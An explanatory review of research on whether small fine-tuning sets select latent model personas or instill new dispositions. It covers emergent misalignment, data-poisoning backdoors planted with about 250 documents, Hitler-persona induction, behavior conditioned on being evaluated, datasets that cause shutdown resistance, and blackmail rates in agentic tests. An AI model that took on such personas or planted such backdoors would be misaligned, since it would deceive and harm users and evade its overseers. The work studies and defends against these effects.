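# Eliciting Latent Dispositions Versus Instilling New Ones With Little Training Data

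## The question, and the training methods behind it

Further training on a few dozen examples, and in some experiments a single one, can change how a language model handles questions that those examples don't cover. There are two basic explanations. One is elicitation, or selection, in which training makes the model use a behavior it already represents, typically one it learned from its original training text. The other is instilling, which researchers also call creation or teaching, in which training gives the model a behavior or an internal structure it lacked.

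Which explanation holds matters more as AI takes over the work of building AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 AI agents in the company's research organization were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, the agents' total was below the human total. Running time is a crude measure, and it doesn't show how much training data AI writes. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which systems to scale or deploy, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Still, AI is clearly doing more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible end to this trend, a system that designs and develops its own successor, which the company says has not happened and is not inevitable. If it did happen, how people shape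 such a system's behavior would matter much more.

Suppose AI systems come to write most of the text, tasks and rewards that train the next generation. A small human part may remain, perhaps a few thousand conversations that people wrote or a file of human verdicts on hard cases. A human anchor is a small body of human-written data or judgments like this, in a pipeline whose other data comes from AI. What it can achieve depends on whether a little data can create dispositions or only select among those the model already has. If a little data can only select, the anchor acts as a pointer. It can pick out honesty, as people understand it, only if the rest of training has left that disposition in the model and the AI-made data has not warped it or crowded it out. If a little data can also create dispositions, the anchor could supply a missing one, but a stray batch of bad data could also create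 one that nobody had thought to look for.

### From text prediction to an assistant

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a huge collection of documents and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. With a base-2 logarithm, the loss is measured in bits, so a token given a probability of 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a token given a probability of 1/1,024 has a loss of ten. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post on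 tracking AI progress, that the average loss over text measures how well the raw model compresses what people write.

Pretraining only trains a model to predict text, but predicting text well requires more than learning word order. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and then begins a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a model needs the procedure for multiplying. Similarly, a model continuing an argument on a web forum needs some representation of the people arguing, including their goals, writing styles and dispositions. Pretraining therefore teaches a model many ways of behaving, because the text contains many kinds of people.

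A model at this point is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions. Developers can still make it act as a rough assistant without further training. Marks and colleagues recall a 2021 method in which Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request, so that the most probable continuation was another helpful reply. The method changed none of the model's parameters, so whatever produced that reply was already in the network or in the prompt.

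Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns the base model into an assistant or a problem solver. One method is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with the responses they want, and train the model to predict those responses token by token, with the same loss used in pretraining. The demonstrations can contain anything, including answers the model would never have written by itself.

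In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of copying example answers. People, another AI model, or a simple program can score these responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program. For mathematics, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward of 1 when the final answer matches the known solution and 0 when it doesn't, which removes the need to train a separate model as a judge.

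The words researchers usually use for post-training don't establish what it does. Kaplan writes that reinforcement learning "teaches" models to solve science problems and to be honest, while Marks and colleagues, at the same company in the same year, write that post-training "elicits and refines" a character.

### One step of GRPO

Most of the relevant reinforcement learning experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question.

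Take one math problem and a group of eight answers, all sampled from the current model. The checker finds two correct and six wrong, so the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. The group mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- for a correct answer, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
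- for a wrong answer, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The eight advantages add up to zero. The optimizer then changes the parameters so that the tokens of the two correct answers become more probable and the tokens of the six wrong ones less so, with each correct answer pushing three times as hard as each wrong one. The balance depends on how hard the problem is for the model at that moment:

| Correct answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
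|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | no signal |
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no signal | none |

Two mechanisms keep the step small. For each token, the algorithm computes the ratio of its new probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once that ratio has moved past a set limit (commonly 20%) in the desired direction, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective. Wu and colleagues' version also adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference copy, usually the model before this training. Then the model samples a new group of answers and the cycle repeats.

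GRPO strengthens only answers that the model wrote itself, which makes the method look like selection by design. If a model has one chance in 10,000 of solving a problem, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight answers will contain a correct one, and the other groups provide no training signal. But each new group comes from the updated model, so a rare habit can become common and then combine with other habits, until the model regularly writes solutions that the base model would practically never have produced. Researchers disagree about whether to call such results selected or created.

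### Capability and disposition

A capability is something a model can do, while a disposition is a standing tendency to behave a certain way across situations, such as honesty or a habit of checking one's work. A model that finds an error in a calculation when asked to look for one has the capability to check. It has the disposition if it rereads its own calculations unprompted, in tax questions as well as physics problems.

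Capabilities and dispositions need different tests. A fair test of a capability is generous, and researchers often use pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves. Pass@k would make no sense as a test of a disposition, since a model that tells the truth in one answer out of sixteen is not honest. A test of a disposition should measure how often the behavior appears under ordinary conditions, including conditions unlike those in the training examples.

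Much of the evidence about tiny training sets consists of mathematics scores, which measure capability, while the human anchor is mainly a problem about dispositions. The two are more closely related than they look, because a change in disposition can raise a score. For example, a model that starts to write out its steps will solve more problems without having learned any new mathematics. But a checker can mark a sum right or wrong, and no comparable checker exists for honesty, so applying a result about arithmetic to character requires a supporting argument.

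### Four senses of "little"

"A little training data" can refer to four different quantities, and a method that is sparing with one may be lavish with another.

The most obvious measure of the amount of training data is the number of distinct examples. Training on a single math problem is the extreme case, but in a run of 1,000 GRPO steps with eight answers per step, the model would still write 8,000 attempts at that problem and the checker would grade each one. The model would therefore get a lot of experience from very little human input.

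The number of labels is separate from the number of examples. A thousand problems without an answer key are a thousand examples with no labels. Wu and colleagues list several studies that train on unlabeled problems, using a reward that comes from the model itself, such as its confidence or the agreement among its answers. Labels also differ in how much information they carry. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, while a page-long demonstration can carry hundreds.

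Training methods also differ in how many parameters they can change. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter nearly every parameter in the network, even with one example. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on instead. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block, which has about 16.8 million parameters, the smallest add-on has 8,192. If such a small change produces a broad new behavior, the network may already have held most of what the behavior needs.

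Finally, compute is the amount of calculation used in training. Pretraining for the Qwen family, the Chinese open-weight models used in many of these experiments, covered up to 36 trillion tokens, while one pass over a thousand conversations of a thousand tokens each covers a million. This sense matters most for misuse, because people with few resources can bring out a dangerous ability if doing so takes only a little data and compute.

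A human anchor is small only in the first two senses. People can write only a limited number of examples and give only a limited number of verdicts, but a developer can train on them repeatedly, spend heavily on each one and let them change every parameter. Experiments that train on one example for a long time therefore resemble the use of a human anchor more closely than experiments that train a tiny add-on.

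### Why behavior alone cannot settle it

Looking for a behavior before training often fails to show whether the model already had it. For example, a model pretrained on a large part of the web will not habitually answer English questions in German, or in a language that a linguist invented last week. Both habits score zero on a test of a thousand English questions, although the model has everything it needs to answer in German and nothing it needs for the invented language.

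In this case anyone can tell the two apart by thinking about what was in the training text. This is harder for honesty or for a method of mathematical reasoning. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that when the only evidence is what a model does, a latent capability may be impossible to distinguish from an absent one. Even a formatting choice can hide an ability. Wu and colleagues found that two Qwen base models did markedly worse on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, when given the questions in the official chat format, although the parameters and the problems were the same. An observer who saw only the lower scores, and then watched training raise them, could easily have credited the training with mathematics the model already knew.

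Behavior after training also doesn't settle whether the training elicited a disposition or taught a new one. Donoway and colleagues note that accuracy improves with more data in both cases. The speed of learning is a better clue, but an ambiguous one. After training on a few replies in German, a model would probably start using German on every topic at once. A rule that is new to the model, such as ending each reply with its word count, might spread just as quickly, because it is simple enough to pin down with a handful of examples. Researchers need other kinds of evidence to tell the two explanations apart: what the pretraining text contained, what the model's internal activity looks like before and after training, how the model behaves under many different prompts, or how much information the training had to supply.

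There are three competing explanations for why a small amount of training data can sometimes change a model's behavior substantially. On the selection view, the model already learned the behavior in pretraining, and the examples only select it. The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is one such account, in which post-training selects and refines one character among the many the model can simulate. On the creation view, a few examples can build a disposition the model did not represent, if they specify it well enough. On the third view, selection and creation differ by degree, which should be measured by how many bits of generalizable information the model absorbed from its training data. Donoway and colleagues call this quantity excess description length.

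## The case that a few examples select a character the model already has

Marks and colleagues use "persona" to mean any character that a model can simulate. They propose that post-training mainly determines which persona answers the user. If so, a little data can have a large effect because it only has to identify a character the model learned in pretraining.

### The persona selection model

The account distinguishes the network from the Assistant, a character whose lines the network writes in conversations with users. Pretraining leaves the network with a probability distribution over personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. This distribution includes many possible versions of the Assistant, some helpful, some rude and some manipulative. Each post-training example, an input x with an output y, is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Training on it gives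 more weight to versions that would have answered x with y, and less to versions that would have answered differently. The result is still a distribution, which the text of a particular conversation narrows further. To predict the effect of a training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer to that input. Training should make the Assistant more like that character.

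Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant's traits explain everything an AI system does, and they leave open whether some agency lies outside the persona. They also allow for new capabilities. No character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's syntax for calling software tools, so post-training has to teach it, and on their account the network learns that the Assistant knows the syntax. The Assistant need not be one consistent character in every context, and some inputs make the network drop the character and continue text as a base model would. The network can also simulate the character poorly. When an assistant states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute the error to the network's limits, not to the character.

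The concession about tool syntax narrows the claim. The persona selection model is mainly a theory of where dispositions come from, and it allows for training to create new skills.

Marks and colleagues do not claim to have originated the idea. They credit Andreas (2022), janus (2022), Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Shanahan and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024), and nostalgebraist (2025). The names janus and nostalgebraist are pseudonyms.

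### How few examples selection needs

Bayes' rule shows why selection can be cheap. To compare two personas, multiply the odds between them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that one persona would give the training answer divided by the probability that the other would:

new odds = old odds × P(y | x, persona B) / P(y | x, persona A)

Suppose the odds are 1 to 1,000 that the Assistant is the rare persona B rather than the usual persona A, and that B is four times as likely as A to give each answer in the training set. Each example then supplies 2 bits of evidence for B, because evidence in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and log₂ 4 = 2. B starts about 10 bits behind, since log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97.

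| Examples | Bits of evidence | Odds of B to A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 to 250 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 to 16 | 6% |
| 5 | 10 | about even | 51% |
| 7 | 14 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 10 | 20 | 1,049 to 1 | 99.9% |

The evidence grows steadily, but the behavior would change abruptly, because B is still unlikely after three examples and nearly certain after seven. These figures hold only if each example is independent evidence. Ten paraphrases of one answer would supply far fewer than 20 bits.

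Researchers have also seen this S-shaped curve in prompting, which changes no parameters. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues prompted Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B with harmless biographical facts about Hitler, written as questions and answers. The model began to identify as Hitler after five to ten facts, with even odds at about six. Its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. On a strict Bayesian reading, the steepness of such a curve gives the bits of evidence per fact, and its midpoint then gives the prior odds. Even odds after six facts would imply prior odds of about 1 to 4,000 if each fact supplied 2 bits, or 1 to 64 if each supplied 1 bit.

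By the same rule, an answer that both personas are equally likely to give has a ratio of 1, or zero bits, so no number of such answers changes the odds. A developer could train on 100,000 polite, correct replies without raising the odds of an honest assistant over one that is honest only when somebody might check, because both are equally likely to write those replies. A few dozen human-written examples of cases where the two personas would behave differently could shift the odds more.

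Pure selection also can't produce a character that the network doesn't represent. Such a character has a prior probability of zero, which stays at zero because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero.

### Where gradient descent departs from Bayes' rule

Training adjusts parameters by gradient descent, which only loosely resembles this arithmetic. Suppose one parameter in a network sets the log-odds of persona B against persona A. The gradient from an example on that parameter is r − w, where w is B's probability before the example and r is the probability Bayes' rule would assign to B afterward. If the example is four times as likely under B as under A, Bayes' rule adds 2 bits to the log-odds of B, whatever the starting odds. The gradient, however, depends on those odds. At odds of 1 to 1,000, w is about 0.001 and r about 0.004, so the gradient is about 0.003. At even odds, w is 0.5 and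 r is 0.8, so the gradient is 0.3, about a hundred times larger.

A rare persona therefore starts more slowly under plain gradient descent than in the table. The size of this delay depends on the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is and has no counterpart in Bayes' rule. Developers generally use optimizers that rescale gradients, which can offset part of the delay.

Training also differs from Bayesian updating because an optimizer responds to each example on every pass through the data, whereas a Bayesian counts each piece of evidence once. Ninety examples over seven passes contribute to the parameter updates 630 times, though the contributions shrink as the model learns to predict the examples.

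In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe medical or sports advice. They then measured how often each model gave unsafe advice in the training domain and in other domains, such as do-it-yourself repairs. After a probit transformation, which converts each rate to the matching point on a bell curve, the two rates fell close to a straight line. Models from different families shared roughly the same line for a given pair of domains, and changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line.

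The slope depended on which layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained. It was 0.63 from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice when they trained only the first three layers, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last layers gave the shallower slope across all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice. The examples and each model's starting point were the same, so the choice of layers should make no difference to an ideal Bayesian, whose conclusion depends only on the prior and the evidence. The effect also depends on the trait, since sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, spread almost completely to new domains whichever layers they trained.

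The Bayesian picture therefore helps a developer predict the direction of a change and which examples matter, but not how many examples a given model will need.

### Insecure code

Emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples leads to broad bad behavior, did more than any other result to draw attention to personas. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) restates and extends the design. In the training data, a user asks for help with a Python task, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that the user didn't request and isn't warned about. One later experiment used 6,000 of these samples, so the dataset isn't tiny.

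After this training, models such as GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice when asked about subjects unrelated to code. Betley's group measured the change with eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up by other researchers, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model.

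Two control datasets help explain it. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, the assistant gave the same insecure code as before, but the user openly asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misalignment on the standard questions.

The classroom control counts against a simpler explanation, that any training on flawed code wears away a model's earlier safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect in its subtitle as an erosion of safety alignment. Erosion may be part of it, but the two datasets contained identical answers, and only training on the unrequested flaws had the broad effect. The datasets differed in what those answers implied about whoever wrote them.

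Later experiments are harder to explain as one bad character taking over. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same prompt and only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3%.

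The same team also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

The persona selection model can accommodate this because it allows the context to shift the distribution over personas. The chat examples are then evidence about what the Assistant is like in chat, and the code examples about what it is like near code. But a theory that permits a different character in every context predicts little until it specifies which contexts the model will treat as alike.

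### Bird names and biographical facts

A second 2025 paper by Betley and colleagues, on what they call weird generalization, used harmless data. In one experiment, they trained a model to use outdated names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. It stated, for example, that the United States has 38 states, which was true only from 1876 to 1889. The bird data did not include the number of states, so the model must have drawn it from what it had learned earlier about the period.

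Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on another dataset, which combines about 3,000 ordinary examples with only 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favorite composer. The 90 questions share an unusual formatting instruction. When asked their names with the same instruction, the resulting models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of replies. They also gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions.

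Millions of people like Wagner, but the 90 facts in the training answers together fit only Hitler. None of those answers demonstrates cruelty or praises dictatorship, yet the trained model also gave misaligned answers. This is what we would expect if the data identified a character and the model filled in the rest from what it already knew about him. It is hard to see how 90 innocuous facts could have taught those attitudes to a network that had never read about Hitler. Interpretability researchers have also found internal features for such characters, which is more direct evidence.

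### The same answer under a different request

If examples work as evidence about a character, a developer should be able to change what a model learns from an answer by changing only the request. A malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to answer a request for a web form with code that has a hidden flaw. But if the user asks for flawed code, both would supply it, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1 and the example provides almost no evidence of malice.

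Inoculation prompting is a technique based on this idea. Researchers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior, then remove it when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried this on two harmless habits. They trained GPT-4.1 on math questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the trained model answered new prompts in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model stopped using capitals but often still answered in Spanish.

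Researchers placed "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every insecure-code example. The model still learned to write insecure code, but its broad misalignment almost disappeared. A placebo prompt that was similar in form to an effective one but didn't mention the code's flaws did not have this effect.

A further experiment by Tan and colleagues tested whether a prompt's effect depends on its meaning. They first trained a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when the prompt said "You are Bob" and in capitals when it said "You are Alice." In a second round, they trained it on answers in capitalized Spanish, with one of the two prompts in front. "You are Bob" now suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. It had this effect only because the model had already learned that Bob answers in Spanish. "You are Alice" suppressed the learning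 of capitals, but more weakly.

In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested a prediction that a developer can check before training. If a prompt makes the original model show the unwanted behavior more often, it should also inoculate better. They compared prompts in several settings, and the correlation between the two effects was positive in four:

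| Unwanted behavior | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Writing code that only passes the visible test | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer in math | 0.57 |
| Writing toxic replies to forum posts | 0.69 |
| Scoring restaurant reviews by an irrelevant cue | 0.90 |

In a fifth case, which didn't fit the pattern, none of the prompts made a Qwen base model cheat on coding tests before training, yet several still reduced the cheating it learned. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the base model didn't act on the prompts because it had no training in following instructions. Small changes in wording also mattered. Telling a model to "behave" as if the user were right inoculated far better than telling it to "respond" that way. In a summary of this work, Anthropic acknowledges that the correlation is noisy and that more passes through the data sometimes weakened the protection.

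Inoculation fits the idea that examples act as evidence, but there are two rival explanations. Tan and colleagues propose that an inoculation prompt makes the answers less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. This explanation resembles the Bayesian one but doesn't depend on characters, so it applies to Spanish and capital letters as well as to malice. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* raises the possibility that a model learns to show a trait only when the training prompt is present, in which case some of the apparent benefit could come from the mismatch between training and test prompts.

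A mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because instructions unrelated to the unwanted behavior also create one, and they did much worse than relevant instructions in tests by Wichers and colleagues. But Dubiński and colleagues found good evidence that the behavior often remains and can be triggered by a cue. They repeated the classroom experiment with GPT-4.1 and got almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they wrapped the questions in wording that resembled the classroom requests, the average rate of misaligned answers was 7.1%.

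Their inoculation of the Hitler dataset is harder for the persona account to explain. They trained with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Without a system prompt, most of the trained models never or almost never identified as Hitler. With the inoculation prompt restored, the models did so in nearly all replies. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the identity back at a substantial rate. A reader who took that instruction as evidence about the speaker would expect fewer strange characters, so the model seems to have responded more to the familiar words than to their meaning.

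### Could the theory have explained the opposite result?

A commenter on the post that introduced the persona selection model objected that the theory would have explained most of its evidence just as well if the experiments had come out the other way. If training on insecure code had left language models well-meaning, a supporter could have said that the training selected a careless programmer. Secure code is hard to write, and most people who write insecure code are careless or untrained, not malicious. The commenter wanted surprising predictions recorded before the results were known.

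Marks replied that the theory predicts only that the trained model will be malicious more often than the original, and that broadly malicious answers are rare in models trained this way. He also disputed that the flaws look careless. By his estimate, about a sixth of the examples contain a command that nobody asked for and that gives every user of a computer full access to a file. Another example, from a health app, loads user-submitted data with a function whose documentation warns against doing so. The commenter answered that careless programmers do such things every day.

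Adding a third persona to the arithmetic shows how much depends on this disagreement. Let the prior weights be 1,000 for a good engineer, 50 for a careless one and 1 for a saboteur, and let the careless engineer and the saboteur each be four times as likely as the good one to write each flawed answer. After ten examples, the good engineer's probability is close to zero. The saboteur's has risen from about 0.1% to about 2% and can't go higher, because the examples don't distinguish sabotage from carelessness. Now suppose the saboteur is twice as likely as the careless engineer to write each flawed answer. Ten examples then change the odds between those two from 50 to 1 against the saboteur to about 20 to 1 in favor.

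Marks is right that malice rises in both cases. But the forecast ranges from 2% to about 95%, depending on a ratio that neither side measured. The objection holds for insecure code alone, because the theory predicts the direction of the change but not its size.

The objection applies even more strongly to a later result from Tan and colleagues. They trained a model to express odd tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and found some emergent misalignment. A harmless eccentric would have been at least as easy to explain as the misalignment, which can easily be explained by saying that odd tastes suggest a hostile contrarian.

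This objection largely doesn't apply to the bird names. Marks pointed out that people who use archaic bird names are surely more likely to be from the 19th century than people who don't, so a null result would have been hard to reconcile with the theory. The commenter conceded that this case is harder to explain away, since doing so would require a sizable group of modern people who use outdated names for fun. The objection doesn't apply to the Hitler dataset either, because its facts point to one individual. If a model had learned them all without taking on anything else about him, that would have counted against selection.

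Inoculation prompting avoids this problem in another way, because the comparison holds the answers fixed and changes only the request. The theory predicts which request should weaken what the model learns, and the tests with Bob and with ranked prompts could have contradicted that prediction. They support the claim that a model learns from what an answer implies in its context. They give weaker support to the claim that the model infers a character, because Tan's explanation in terms of surprise makes many of the same predictions.

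Other kinds of forward prediction have had mixed success. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted their lines on some models and used those lines to predict how far a trait would spread in a model they had left out. The predictions accounted for a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice, so the spread of a trait has a regular structure. But the method starts from a known trait and a measured rate in the training domain, so it doesn't predict which character a new dataset will select.

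*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) addresses that harder task. An automated search produced 6,575 datasets, most with about 150 examples, that look like ordinary training data but cause one of eight unrelated behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. On a sample of 64 datasets, machine learning researchers tried to identify a behavior that the data would cause. They were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right in 86%.

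Ye and colleagues built the collection with a search that favored datasets whose effects are hard to foresee, which partly explains the researchers' poor score. The language model's score shows that the text still contained usable clues. Data that isn't artificial can also have unforeseen effects. For example, a dataset of business skills used in training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. None of this tests the persona selection model directly, since the researchers were free to guess by any method. In a direct test, researchers would consider what sort of character would have written each dataset, predict the model's behavior from that, and record the prediction before training the model.

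## The case that a little data can create a new disposition

The most direct challenge to the selection view is to use a small amount of data to teach a model something its pretraining text could not have contained. Researchers have done this with arbitrary trigger phrases and invented rules. Supporters of the selection view can reply that the training only combined parts the model already had, so much of the dispute is about whether a new combination of old parts counts as a new disposition.

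### A meaningless phrase that changes the output

A backdoor is a behavior that a model shows only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is an arbitrary phrase, ordinary text doesn't link it to the behavior, so a model can learn the link only from planted examples.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many planted documents it takes to create a backdoor in a model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to make each one write gibberish after a trigger. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The planted text made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens, yet the backdoor worked about as well in them as in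 the smallest models.

Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data. In the Bayesian account of persona selection, one possible reason the share matters so little is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they provide almost no evidence about what should follow it. In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered far more than the number of clean ones, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000.

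In a separate experiment, however, further training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger that Souly and colleagues had planted to switch the output from English to German. They did not test whether such backdoors survive the post-training that produces an assistant, or whether more complex behaviors need more examples.

Supporters of selection can point out that the second model already knew German. Two studies of Gaperon, a family of French and English models, show how much a backdoor reuses components the model already has. During pretraining, Gaperon's developers planted harmless triggers, three-word Latin phrases that switch the output from English to French or German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They compared the ten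 heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for the language of ordinary text. The two lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and the language, while two random lists would usually share none. They conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components instead of forming a separate circuit.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the 8-billion-parameter model more closely and found a part of the mechanism that looks less like reuse of what the model already had. In layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32, many heads together combine the pieces of the trigger into a signal at the last position of the input. These heads had almost no effect when the trigger's nine tokens were scrambled, although its three whole words worked in nearly any order. In most of the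 middle and later layers, simple classifiers trained to tell French from English labeled the signal as English. The signal became a preference for French words only in the last layer, where one block accounted for about 63% of the effect.

The evidence for this hidden middle stretch is weaker than for its two ends. In many of the layers where the signal seems best hidden, ordinary French has no stable direction of its own in the model's activity, so it is unclear what the signal is hidden from. Kulumba and colleagues therefore rely mainly on interventions. Corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French, but it also damaged the model's other abilities.

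The two studies are compatible. The machinery for producing French existed for other reasons, but a detector for one arbitrary Latin phrase would not help a model predict ordinary text. The planted documents must therefore have created that detector, or at least connected existing parts to serve as one.

### Behavior learned from descriptions

The planted documents showed the behavior itself, with the trigger followed by gibberish or German. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested whether describing a behavior could be enough to instill it. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about the chatbots, with no examples of their responses, and then asked it to respond as each one.

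Training on 300 identical copies of each description had no clear effect. With 300 different paraphrases, the model performed the right task in 17% of tests, up from 2% before fine-tuning. Even the smallest models in the study learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, so storing a fact about a chatbot was much easier than acting on it.

A weak tendency can still matter if later training strengthens it. Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, to write movie reviews. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and a review in German earned 10 more, though the prompt didn't mention German. After 500 steps, a model previously trained on the Pangolin descriptions answered in German 88% of the time, while a control model trained on the other descriptions never discovered the bonus. Afterward the first model tended to use German under other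 chatbots' names too. The descriptions had made German replies likely enough for the rewards to reinforce them.

According to a summary by Marks and colleagues, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to Python code only during an evaluation. The trained model added them when the prompt said it was being evaluated, or when it could infer that it was. It was responding to a feature of the situation that could appear in many forms, so its behavior is closer to a disposition than a reaction to one fixed phrase would be.

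Marks and colleagues see both experiments as consistent with selection, because they treat a statement about the Assistant as evidence about its character, just as a sample answer is. Berglund and colleagues concede that GPT-3 had already learned to answer in German during pretraining, and that a harder test would use tasks with no examples in the pretraining data. The argument for selection is even stronger for type hints, because human writing is full of people who take more care when someone is checking their work. The documents may have attached this familiar trait to a new subject.

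*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) offers the best mechanistic support for this reply. It studies cases in which fine-tuned models act on the implications of facts scattered through their training data. In many of them, fine-tuning a small LoRA add-on amounted to adding one constant vector to the model's internal activity, which pushed the model toward a general concept. Training such a vector from scratch produced the same generalization. A constant vector was enough even for backdoors, where one would expect the model to have to learn a new conditional rule. If adding the same vector in every context yields different behavior with and without the trigger, the rest of the network must already treat the two cases differently.

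This finding doesn't contradict the detector in Gaperon, because Gaperon's developers planted the trigger during pretraining, which adjusts every parameter and leaves more room for new structure. But the finding does mean that a behavior can look new and conditional even when the underlying change to the model is very simple.

### Documents that explain a value

Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. In alignment midtraining, developers train the model on documents about how an AI system should behave and, often, why. This is a smaller intervention than altering the pretraining data, and it comes before the model sees examples of the desired behavior.

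Li and colleagues (2026) call their version model spec midtraining, after the specifications in which developers set out how a model should behave. The account of its results here comes mainly from *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, an independent reproduction by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026). In one test, a model is in charge of tasks where it could achieve its goal by harmful means, such as blackmail. The control condition used the same roughly 10,000 fine-tuning examples without the documents. The table gives the rate of harmful actions that Li's group reported and the rate that Baines and colleagues measured on the same released models.

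| Model and measurement | Before alignment training | Examples only | Documents, then examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, repeated | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, repeated | 51% | 14% | 11% |

For Qwen2.5, the documents made a large difference that the examples alone did not. For Qwen3, the examples did most of the work.

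The documents also gave some protection against bad examples. When Baines and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 themselves and reversed 2% of the examples to show the opposite behavior, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% with the documents, compared with 65% without them. When 20% of the examples were reversed, even the model trained on the documents returned to its original rate.

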